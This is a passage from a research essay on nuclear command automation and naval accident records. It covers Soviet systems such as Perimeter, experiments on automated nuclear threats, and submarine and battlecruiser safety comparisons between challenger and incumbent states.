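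That option complicates Horowitz's argument. The United States prepared to launch quickly even though it had missile submarines that an attacker would have struggled to find. One explanation is that a state can trust one part of its nuclear forces and fear for another. Submarines at sea might survive an attack that destroyed missiles in their silos or killed the president.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

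On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He later estimated that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, write that he was suspicious because five missiles seemed too few and ground radars had not detected any.

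Much of this account comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. It is also uncertain what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have noticed the same inconsistencies.

The wording on the screen made his task harder. The satellites had detected a flash, but the software presented its interpretation as fact. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen that said only "flash" would have encouraged him to look for other explanations.

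Another Soviet computer program, VRYAN, shows how automation can reinforce leaders' fears. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed it to compare American and Soviet strength and warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States sought the ability to win a nuclear war. The program's results then seemed to confirm that belief. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust numerical answers. Soviet insecurity was both a reason to build the program and a source of errors in its data.

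### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's most notorious automated system is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Its purpose was to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, it worked as follows:

1. Officials activated the system during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for light, radiation, shock waves and changes in air pressure from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
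3. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to a few officers in an underground bunker.
5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to missiles in their silos.

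In this version people still made the final decision, so Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself. But the officers in the bunker would have been fairly junior, and the system would already have signalled to them that their country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were silent.

Former Soviet officials disagree about how automated Perimeter was and whether it ever entered service. In interviews in the early 1990s, two said the Soviet Union had studied or developed such a system but never deployed it, although they may have been referring to a fully automatic version. Other officials said it was active. According to Depp and Scharre, senior Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

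The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although disclosing it could have deterred an attack. Former officers explained that the system was meant to influence their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the danger from a false alarm like Petrov's while creating a different danger. If an accidental nuclear explosion had coincided with a communications failure while the system was active, the officers in the bunker could have mistaken the explosion for an attack.

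### What each side automated

Both superpowers automated missile detection and the transmission of orders, but left people to judge whether an alarm was real. They differed most clearly in their plans for what would happen if their leaders died.

| Task | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detect missiles and pass on the warning | Largely automated | Largely automated |
| Judge whether the warning is real | Officers compared satellites and radars | Officers such as Petrov |
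| Transmit a launch order | Automated once a person had started it | Automated network for sending orders |
| Keep command going after a strike on the leaders | Crewed command aircraft | Perimeter, by most accounts |

This difference fits Horowitz's argument, because Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would cripple their ability to retaliate. But American leaders also feared that a strike would kill them, which is why the United States kept a command aircraft ready to take off. That fear can therefore explain why each country wanted a backup, but not why only one chose a largely automated one. Money, geography or the Soviet leadership's distrust of its own officers might also have influenced the choice.

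The comparison also can't separate insecurity from rank. The Soviet Union was both the challenger and the more frightened state, so the challenger argument would lead to the same prediction. It had submarines and thousands of nuclear warheads, so an outsider who counted its weapons would probably have considered its second-strike capability secure. Researchers would need evidence of what leaders believed at the time. Otherwise, they could call any state "insecure" after seeing that it had automated.

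The American record is also much fuller than the Soviet one. After the June 1980 alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and wrote a *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The National Security Archive notes that the history of Perimeter's development can be settled only if Russia declassifies its records.

### Poseidon and the American policy

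Russia and the United States still differ in what they are willing to automate. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin confirmed the project in 2018 and presented it as a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could stop their missiles. A weapon that travels underwater would avoid those defences.

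Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon would add little to Russia's ability to retaliate. It could hit only targets near a coast, and even at its reported top speed of 70 knots it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. The role of AI is unclear. One Russian source suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade enemy submarine hunters, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple. As of 2019, there was no evidence that it could choose its own targets.

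*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing. Horowitz writes that outsiders still dispute whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment.

The greatest danger would come from sending a nuclear-armed drone on patrol. A ballistic missile has no crew either, but launching one is already a decision to attack. The drone would be in the air before anyone had decided to use its weapon, and its operators could lose contact with it. Depp and Scharre point out that in 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

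American commanders have been reluctant to take that risk. The B-21, a new American bomber, is designed so it could eventually fly without a crew, but in 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted people on board for nuclear missions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

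This wording leaves a lot of room for automation. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer could satisfy the policy by passing on an algorithm's recommendation to launch. If the officer did not examine the evidence, the machine would have made the judgment even with an officer involved. They also propose having two AI systems, trained on different data, check each other, much as the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

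For now the United States seems in little hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that these uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

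The argument predicts this caution in a state that trusts its second-strike capability. In 2019, however, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American version of Dead Hand because they feared that new weapons left too little time to respond. Their proposal also fits the argument, since they doubted that the United States could retaliate without automation.

Russia fits this argument less well. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers partly to its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, so that it might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That differs from the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. If any military weakness counts as nuclear insecurity, the argument becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that challengers take more risk.

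### North Korea, Pakistan and China

North Korea and Pakistan should be better tests, because both have small arsenals and much stronger rivals. Horowitz suggests that they might be more tempted by automation than other nuclear powers, but he gives no evidence that either has automated its nuclear forces.

A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. "Automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders to launch the weapons, rather than that a computer would launch them. Either way, the law shows a government responding to the fear of decapitation by leaving fewer decisions to make after an attack. Pakistan's plans are even less clear.

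The evidence from China is mixed. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise a disarming attack sooner, which fits the argument. But AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Such projects might be too secret to appear in published requests, so their absence is only weak evidence of restraint.

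### Would an automated threat work?

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader might make the threat more convincing by activating a computer programmed to launch regardless of the consequences, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

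In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

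The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat (p < 0.001). They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin with a NATO attack (20%, compared with 10.9% of the other group). However, between 42% and 47% of each group supported an attack.

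The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Unlike participants in the first, they were not told that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but it did not significantly reduce support for a NATO attack.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024, and each considered both versions. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.02). But they did not find the automated threat more credible, and put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

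The public and the politicians also disagreed about accidents. In the first experiment, participants thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, while the members of parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before using such a system. If leaders assume this testing has been done, they may underestimate the danger of a system that a frightened government has rushed into service.

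The experiments leave out one of the hardest parts of making an automated threat, which is proving that the system exists. A government would not want to show an enemy its source code, and it could gain the same advantage by bluffing. The participants were also the targets of the threat, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a leader would risk making it.

The results suggest a motive for automation that, unlike the one in Horowitz's argument, does not depend on nuclear insecurity. Even a state with a secure second-strike capability could use an automated threat to seize territory. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would be most tempted to do this if it were losing a conventional war or were weaker than its opponent. This resembles the argument that challengers gamble because they have more to gain.

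### Reasons for doubt

Leaders' desire to control decisions about nuclear war may outweigh their fear of losing the ability to retaliate. AI Frontiers argues that no leader, elected or not, would hand over the most important decision of their life. Military officers similarly prefer weapons that they control and that work reliably. Even Perimeter's designers reportedly left the decision to launch with people, which suggests that a frightened state can automate to some extent and still be reluctant to hand over that decision.

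Automation can also make a hasty decision less likely. If software recognises a launch two minutes sooner, leaders have two more minutes to check whether it is real. Software could compare data from more sensors, or keep communications working after an attack so that leaders had less reason to launch early. An insecure state that automated these tasks well might become safer. A test of the argument should therefore distinguish systems that give people more time and evidence from those that take decisions away from them, rather than just count automated systems.

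The lack of direct evidence is a bigger problem. Horowitz himself says it is too early to assess AI's effects on nuclear stability empirically. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they keep their command systems secret. The Cold War systems did not use machine learning, and the survey experiments concern a hypothetical crisis.

### How to tell insecurity from rank

The insecurity and challenger arguments lead to different predictions about a state that is behind in AI but certain that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If being behind matters more, the state should cut corners when it is close enough to catch up and strongly opposed to the leader. If nuclear insecurity matters more, it should be cautious with AI in its nuclear forces. A technology leader that fears for its nuclear forces should take more risks with AI in those forces if insecurity matters more, and be cautious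 if being behind does.

China may provide a test over the next decade. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If the insecurity argument is right and the larger arsenal makes Chinese leaders more confident that they could retaliate, they should become less interested in risky nuclear automation, even if China remains behind in AI. In the race models, a larger arsenal should make little difference unless it also changes the technological gap or how much each side fears the other's victory.

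The United States could provide a test in the other direction. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals because they see gaps in their ability to deter an attack. If the insecurity argument is right, American leaders would become more willing to automate if they lost confidence in their submarines or command systems, even though the United States would still be the incumbent.

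The two arguments also differ in which military systems they cover. A challenger trying to catch up has a reason to hurry with drones, targeting software and logistics as well as nuclear systems. Nuclear insecurity mainly affects missile warning, command and the weapons meant for retaliation. A state that rushed its drones into service but kept computers out of its launch procedures would fit the challenger argument better.

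They also suggest different remedies. If insecurity is the cause, a state with submarines that are harder to find or better-protected communications should feel less need to automate, even if it remains behind in AI. A rival could increase that insecurity without taking risks with its own nuclear weapons. The US Navy's research office, for example, has tried to use machine learning to track objects at sea better than people can. If such work made Russian or Chinese leaders doubt that their submarines could survive, they might turn to automation. Any resulting accident would happen in their systems, although American progress had helped to cause it.

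## Accidents at sea when leaders and challengers built the same ships

If being behind makes states careless, challengers should have more accidents than incumbents. The best test is a technology that both used at about the same time, because they then faced similar hazards. Nuclear submarines and the battlecruisers of the First World War allow this comparison, but the results conflict. The Soviet Union, the challenger, had many more serious submarine accidents than the United States, even allowing for its larger fleet. In 1916, however, the incumbent, Britain, lost three battlecruisers to internal explosions, perhaps because their crews had bypassed safety measures to fire faster.

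### The first nuclear submarines

A nuclear submarine can stay underwater for months because its reactor, unlike a diesel engine, needs no air. In most designs, water under high pressure carries heat away from the reactor's fuel. If the water escapes, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. In a criticality accident, the chain reaction runs out of control, usually within a fraction of a second.

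The United States built the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in January 1955. According to the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), engineers had first built a trial reactor on land in Idaho, inside a submarine hull surrounded by a tank of water, and started it in March 1953. The Americans then also hurried, taking a ballistic missile submarine from first idea to deployment in five years, partly by lengthening the hulls of existing designs. The Naval Submarine League describes a programme in the early 1960s with five new designs and eleven navy yards building and repairing submarines.

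According to *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996), a study for a Nordic research programme on nuclear safety, the Soviet Union started later but built more nuclear vessels than all other countries combined. Its first two boats had such serious design weaknesses that the navy later replaced their entire reactor compartments, although no accident had forced it to.

The two navies also differed on cooling reactors with liquid metal instead of water. The Americans tried it in one submarine, the *Seawolf*, and replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one after almost two years. The Soviets tried it in K-27. The coolant froze on the submarine's first voyage in 1964, and the reactor had a much worse accident in 1968, but the Soviets still used liquid metal in a later class of submarines. Four of the nine Soviet accidents in which a reactor lost its cooling involved liquid-metal reactors.

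### K-19

K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, carried three and had to surface to fire them. The first American equivalent carried 16 and could launch them underwater, so the Soviet navy was well behind.

On 4 July 1961, K-19 was on an exercise in the North Atlantic when a pipe in one of its two reactors cracked. Ølgaard reports that the probable cause was a test before the boat entered service. During the test, the pressure gauges did not work, and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice what the reactor's designers had intended. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report this, so nobody repaired the damage. When the crew noticed the pressure falling at sea, he continued at full speed.

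The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept heating and reached 800°C. Sailors wearing gas masks and raincoats went into the reactor compartment in teams of three, for five to ten minutes at a time, to weld a cooling system that used the boat's drinking water. The system worked, but seven of the sailors died of radiation sickness within about ten days, and an officer died three months later. Some Western sources put the death toll as high as 30, out of a crew of 139.

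Some sources say K-19 had no emergency cooling system because installing one would have delayed the boat. Another says it had one that failed. If the first account is correct, K-19 is a clear example of a challenger knowingly giving up safety for speed. But haste doesn't explain why the damage a test did to the new reactor went unreported, since even a government in a great hurry would want to know about it.

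### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

Less than two years later, the United States lost the *Thresher*, the first of a new class that was fast, quiet and able to dive deep. It sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Paul Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the navy thinks happened:

1. A brazed joint in a seawater pipe failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding.
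2. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the boat without propulsion.
3. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air so that the boat would rise. Moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked them.

The *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, but only if this did not delay the boat. It found that 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The technology leader therefore also put its schedule ahead of testing, even after the tests had begun to reveal a serious problem.

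The American response was unusually thorough. The navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, which reduced their performance during the Cold War. Within two months it had created the SUBSAFE safety programme, which covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and allow it to surface. Workers must sign a record of each job on these parts, and the navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive technical standards. Engineers in a separate office decide on exceptions, and a third office audits the work.

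Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in 2003, it lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The navy had not certified the *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, but Sullivan said the programme would not have prevented its loss. Ølgaard considers a faulty weapon the most likely cause.

This comparison probably makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it was, because the earlier losses include many older diesel submarines. Sullivan was also responsible for the programme's technical requirements, but he acknowledged that its standards had slipped. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who treated requirements as goals.

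Callaghan (1987) writes in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* that the disaster also helped Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, promote his strict management methods more widely. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join the nuclear programme, according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

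### Comparing the accident rates

Ølgaard collected reports of 61 accidents and lesser incidents on nuclear ships, almost all of them submarines, and discarded 20 that were too vague, not credible or duplicates. He left out collisions and groundings because they had rarely led to serious accidents. He classed an accident as severe if the vessel sank, needed a new reactor or had to leave service, or if more than five people died. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

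| To 1994 | Reactor-years | All events | Severe accidents | Reactor accidents | Severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,600 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Britain and France | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 7,700 | 35 | about 20 | 16 | 2.6 |

The Soviet rate of severe accidents per reactor-year was nearly five times the American rate. This understates the difference between boats, because most Soviet submarines had two reactors while American ones had one, and a fire or flood threatens a whole boat however many reactors it has. *Operational and accident survey of Russian nuclear submarines for risk assessments* (2008) counted 4,991 years of vessel operation and 9,335 reactor-years from 1959 to 2007, or about 1.9 reactors per vessel. At that ratio, the Soviet fleet had about 4.9 severe accidents per 1,000 boat-years by 1994, almost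 nine times the American rate. The true difference is probably a little smaller, because the American reactor-years include aircraft carriers with more than one reactor.

These ratios are rough because there were only two severe American accidents. The difference in reactor accidents is much harder to attribute to chance. If American reactors had been as dangerous as Soviet ones, the United States would have been expected to have seven or eight reactor accidents by 1994, and the chance of having none would have been less than one in a thousand. By the end of 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, almost as many as the Soviet and Russian fleet had by 1994. The Department of Energy still reports no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment, which does not rule out minor ones. Ølgaard, for instance, mentions a small coolant leak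 on an American submarine, which the crew repaired at sea.

The United States had fewer accidents than the Soviet Union, but it may not have had a lower death rate. Its two severe accidents, the sinkings of the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, killed everyone on board, 228 people in all, or about 63 per 1,000 American reactor-years. The Soviet fleet would have matched that rate by 1994 with about 490 deaths, or about 260 if the comparison is per boat-year. Ølgaard gives no Soviet total, and his sources differ even on how many died on K-19.

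The 2008 survey found that accident rates started high in each generation of Soviet submarines and then settled at a lower level, as they usually do for a new technology. This fits the idea that challengers have more accidents at first because they are inexperienced. But the survey also found a cluster of accidents and incidents between 1984 and 1987, when the Soviet navy had been running nuclear submarines for more than 25 years. Some later accidents involved old designs. In 1989 a first-generation submarine lost its coolant near Bear Island, north of Norway, and damaged its reactor core.

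Fires accounted for 11 of the 35 Soviet events, and three submarines sank after fires that started under water: K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and K-278 (*Komsomolets*) in 1989. None of these fires began in the reactor. Ølgaard concludes that Soviet submarines had poor fire protection, crews with too little firefighting training, or both.

### What secrecy does to the count

After the Soviet Union collapsed, a great deal of information about its accidents came out, and by 1996 more was available about them than about Western ones. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to make the Soviet record look too good. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity.

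At the Soviet rate, Western navies would have had about 11 severe accidents by 1994, but Ølgaard counted three. Hiding another eight would have been difficult, because a severe accident usually sinks a submarine, ruins a reactor or kills several people. Small fires and leaks would have been much easier to hide, so the comparison of all events is less reliable.

Ølgaard also checked the Soviet reports against physical evidence. The Soviet navy dumped damaged reactors in the Kara Sea, off the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and kept other damaged submarines afloat at its bases. He matched all the known damaged reactors to accidents on his list. The navy dumped K-19's old reactor compartment in 1965 with fuel still in both reactors, and another compartment dumped that year probably came from K-11, which had a criticality accident during refuelling. The match suggests that his list includes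 most of the worst Soviet reactor accidents, but this check would miss accidents that left the reactor usable.

Reactor-years also don't measure how heavily each navy used its submarines, since one in port counts as much as one on patrol under Arctic ice. If American submarines spent more of their time at sea, their safety advantage was larger than these figures suggest.

### Britain and France

Britain and France also started behind the United States, but they were its allies and had little to fear from its lead. Their safety records should have been like the Soviet Union's if being behind is enough to cause accidents, and better if hostility towards the leader matters.

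Britain built its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, with American help. *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion* (Gareth Jones, 2021) says Britain had lost about four years working on gas-cooled reactors. Its researchers had ruled out water-cooled ones partly because they thought them less safe. In 1958 Britain agreed to buy a complete American reactor and engine set for the submarine. Rickover recommended an older model because it was proven, but the Royal Navy chose a newer and more powerful one. Jack Edwards, a senior scientist on the British programme, later estimated that without American help the submarine would have taken about two years longer to build and been inferior.

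Britain based its next reactors on the American design, but Jones writes that the two countries did not work together on submarine reactors again until the mid-1990s. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes a much more continuous partnership. If Jones is right, Britain received a tested design but had to learn to operate it largely on its own.

Neither country had a reactor accident that Ølgaard knew of. The one severe accident was on the French submarine *Émeraude*, where a steam condenser exploded in March 1994 and killed ten people, including the captain. British accidents have mostly been less serious. HMS *Torbay* ran aground in 2009 and HMS *Astute* in 2010, according to Mordaunt's parliamentary answer *Nuclear Submarines* (2015). But two men died in an accident on HMS *Tireless* (Lewis, *HMS Tireless Fatal Accident*). In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built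 to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the middle of the Atlantic, which Arms Control Wonk's *When SSBNs Collide* (2009) called "embarrassing" for both navies.

These records look much better than the Soviet one, but they are too short to prove much. At the Soviet rate, Britain and France together would have expected only one reactor accident by 1994, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Their one severe accident puts their rate of severe accidents close to the Soviet Union's, but a safer fleet could easily have had one by chance.

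They also had other reasons to hurry. Both feared the Soviet Union, even if not the United States. In 1957, the head of Britain's navy, Lord Mountbatten, worried that politicians would back a nuclear-powered tanker instead of the *Dreadnought*. He thought this would suit the air force, which wanted to keep control of Britain's nuclear weapons. A navy can therefore feel it is racing its own country's air force.

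### Lag, enmity or organisation?

At least three things could explain the Soviet Union's accident record. It was behind the United States, it was hostile to it, and its navy handled mistakes differently from the US Navy.

Lag explains some of the early Soviet accidents, because the first boats had immature reactors and inexperienced crews. But Britain and France also lagged, so it cannot be the whole explanation unless they avoided similar accidents by luck. Lag is also a poor explanation for the accidents of the 1980s, since by then the Soviet navy had more reactor-years of experience than any other.

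Enmity fits K-19 better. Race models predict that a laggard will cut corners if it strongly opposes the leader and is close enough to catch up, and leaving out an emergency cooling system to save time would be that kind of choice. But the United States was just as hostile to the Soviet Union, and after the *Thresher* sank it accepted shallower dives and slower, more careful work. Being ahead may have made this easier, but its leaders could still have decided that they could not slow down while the Soviet Union was building so many submarines.

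Organisation explains the widest range of accidents. All five Soviet criticality accidents happened while the reactor was shut down, during refuelling or other work, and Ølgaard attributes them to human error and missing instruments. On K-11 in February 1965, workers lifted the reactor's lid too high and pulled the control rods out with it. No one had marked the safe height correctly, and no neutron detectors were running. One Western source says this happened twice, because experts spent five days investigating the first accident, reached the wrong conclusion and had the lid lifted again. In 1985 another Soviet submarine had a criticality accident during refuelling. The Soviet navy would have been less likely to repeat the accident if it had learned from K-11 as the Americans learned from the *Thresher*.

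A comparison within the United States supports the same conclusion. The US Navy has had no known criticality accident, but the US Army had one in 1961 at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho, which killed three people. Both services had the same national lead and the same enemy. Their reactors were different, however, and one accident is too little evidence to credit the navy's better record entirely to Rickover's methods.

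The three explanations can overlap. A government that feels it is losing may reward officers for finishing on time and punish those who report problems, in which case enmity would cause bad organisation. Soviet leaders may also have known how dangerous their submarines were and decided that fixing them would cost too much. Still, organisation seems the best explanation for why Soviet accidents continued for so long, while being behind and in a hurry probably made the first ones worse.

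### A sinking in China

China is the most relevant challenger today, but little is known about its submarine accidents. In September 2024 a US defence official said that China's newest nuclear-powered attack submarine, the first of the Zhou class, had sunk beside a pier while under construction. *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank during construction, US official says* (Copp, 2024) reports that the submarine probably sank between May and June, when satellite images showed the kind of cranes needed to raise it. A US military official confirmed the sinking to CBS News (*New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank, U.S. official says*).

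The official did not know why the new submarine sank, according to KSL's *Chinese nuclear-powered submarine sank earlier this year, US official says*, so the sinking can't be assumed to be another K-19, even though China has been expanding its navy very quickly. An open hatch, a bad weld or a crane operator's mistake could sink a submarine even if the shipyard's work was not rushed. The incident therefore does not show that China takes more risk than the United States. Ølgaard's method would probably have left it out, because he generally excluded accidents in harbours and shipyards.

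### The battlecruisers

Battlecruisers carried guns as heavy as a battleship's but gave up armour for speed. Britain, the incumbent, built the first ones, and Germany, the challenger, followed with ships that generally had thicker armour and smaller guns. Britain wanted ships that could chase enemy raiders across the oceans, while Germany expected to fight mainly in the North Sea. Britain's worldwide commitments were therefore one reason its ships had less protection.

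The greatest danger on board was the propellant, the explosive charges that fire a gun's shells. Crews kept it in magazines deep in the ship and hoisted it to the gun turrets. Doors and shutters along the way were supposed to stop a fire in a turret from reaching the magazine. Crews could shoot faster by leaving the doors open and stacking charges outside the magazine, but a turret fire could then spread more easily to the magazine.

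Germany had an early warning of this danger at the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, when a British shell set fire to charges in the battlecruiser *Seydlitz*. The fire destroyed two turrets and killed more than 150 men, but the ship survived because its crew flooded the magazines. In the usual account, the German navy then limited how many charges crews could have outside the magazines and improved the barriers against fire. No British ship had a comparable fire in that battle. British gunnery had been poor, and some British officers concluded that their ships needed to fire faster.

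The two fleets met again at Jutland on 31 May 1916, with 151 British warships against 99 German ones (Brooks, 2016, *The Battle of Jutland*). Three British battlecruisers, the *Indefatigable*, the *Queen Mary* and the *Invincible*, blew up after only a few hits each. About 3,300 men died on them, nearly half of the 6,768 British killed and wounded in the battle. No German battlecruiser exploded. After the second loss, the British commander, David Beatty, said, "There seems to be something wrong with our bloody ships today!" He later said there was something wrong with "our system" too.

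Nicholas Lambert's *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (1998) takes up that second remark. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Lambert concluded that crews stacked bags of cordite, the British propellant, inside the turrets to fire faster. If so, the crews and their officers traded safety for performance, as people now fear will happen with military AI.

There are two main rival explanations:

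- The armour was too thin. Lambert notes that this is almost the only point on which nearly all authorities agree. It would explain how shells got in, but not why so few hits destroyed whole ships.
- The propellant was less stable. German charges were slower to explode, and most of each charge was in a brass case, while the British used cloth bags. At Jutland, the *Seydlitz* and another German battlecruiser, the *Derfflinger*, again lost turrets to fire, but their magazines did not explode.

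British ships also blew up outside battle. The battleship *Bulwark* exploded at anchor in 1914, the cruiser *Natal* in 1915 and the battleship *Vanguard* in 1917. These disasters show that British ammunition could be dangerous even when no German shell hit the ship, although careless storage or handling may also have contributed.

The best evidence for Lambert's explanation comes from Beatty's flagship, the *Lion*. Before Jutland, its chief gunner had tightened the rules for handling charges and limited how many could be outside the magazine. A German shell hit one of the *Lion*'s turrets and started a fire that killed nearly everyone there, but the crew had closed the magazine doors and flooded the magazine, and the ship survived. The *Lion* used British propellant and had relatively thin armour, so careful handling probably made a difference. But this was one hit on one ship, and another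 shell might have done more damage.

All three explanations may be partly true. Thin armour could let a shell into the turret, unstable propellant could make the fire more violent, and stacked charges could spread it to the magazine. According to Rasor, investigators could not agree on a cause after the battle. Naval officers also had a reason to prefer the armour explanation, because it put the blame on the designers rather than the crews.

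Jutland is evidence that an incumbent can take more risk than its challenger, but not that it does so because it is the incumbent. Both navies were at war and had good reasons to fire quickly. The Germans may have taken less risk because they had already seen what a turret fire could do. The explosions also resulted from combat, so they are only a partial guide to peacetime military accidents.

### What would settle the question

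These are only two comparisons, and each can be explained in more than one way. The submarines support the claim that challengers have more accidents, and the battlecruisers support the claim that incumbents sometimes accept more risk. In both, the navy that did better had reformed its methods after a disaster or near-disaster, the US Navy after the *Thresher* and the German navy after the fire in the *Seydlitz*. A disaster is not enough by itself to make a navy safer, since the Soviet navy had a similar warning with K-19 and continued to have reactor accidents for nearly three decades.

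Researchers could distinguish between the explanations with better data. In 2019, graduate students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison compiled a catalogue of nuclear submarine accidents in several countries since 1958, which the Outrider Foundation (2019) described as the first comprehensive one. But a catalogue depends on what navies admit, so researchers would also need each navy's own incident logs, with a shared definition of an accident and the number of days each boat spent at sea. Even allied records have gaps. For example, central British records of small submarine fires begin only in 1987.

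With those logs, researchers could compare navies at the same stage of experience, such as the first ten years of each programme. If challengers have more accidents only because they are learning, most of the difference should disappear. Britain and France could also become more useful for comparison as their records grow. They would need about 1,440 reactor-years without a reactor accident, nearly three times their total by 1994, before researchers could be 95% confident that their accident rate was below the Soviet one.

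To learn who knowingly accepted the danger, historians would need records of particular decisions. For K-19, they would need to know whether the emergency cooling system was left out and, if so, who left it out and whether they did it because they feared the Americans. For the *Thresher*, they would need to know who decided that checking the pipes was not worth a delay, and why.

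## Software accidents in the best-funded military

The US Navy's submarine record suggests that a rich and experienced military can learn to run dangerous machines safely. But the US military's record with older software gives reasons to doubt that it will be the safest adopter of AI. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding examines cases in which American crews with advanced computers shot down an airliner, missed an incoming missile, killed friendly airmen and steered into a tanker. He traces these accidents to how the Pentagon bought and developed the software, often many years earlier.

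### Why operators' warnings come too late

Most American military software has followed a sequence that engineers call the waterfall model:

1. Officials write down what the software must do.
2. A contractor designs it.
3. Programmers write the code.
4. Testers and operators try it out.
5. The military puts it into service.

Operators have little say until the fourth step, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Yet Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which estimated that 70 to 90% of decisions important to safety are made at the concept stage.

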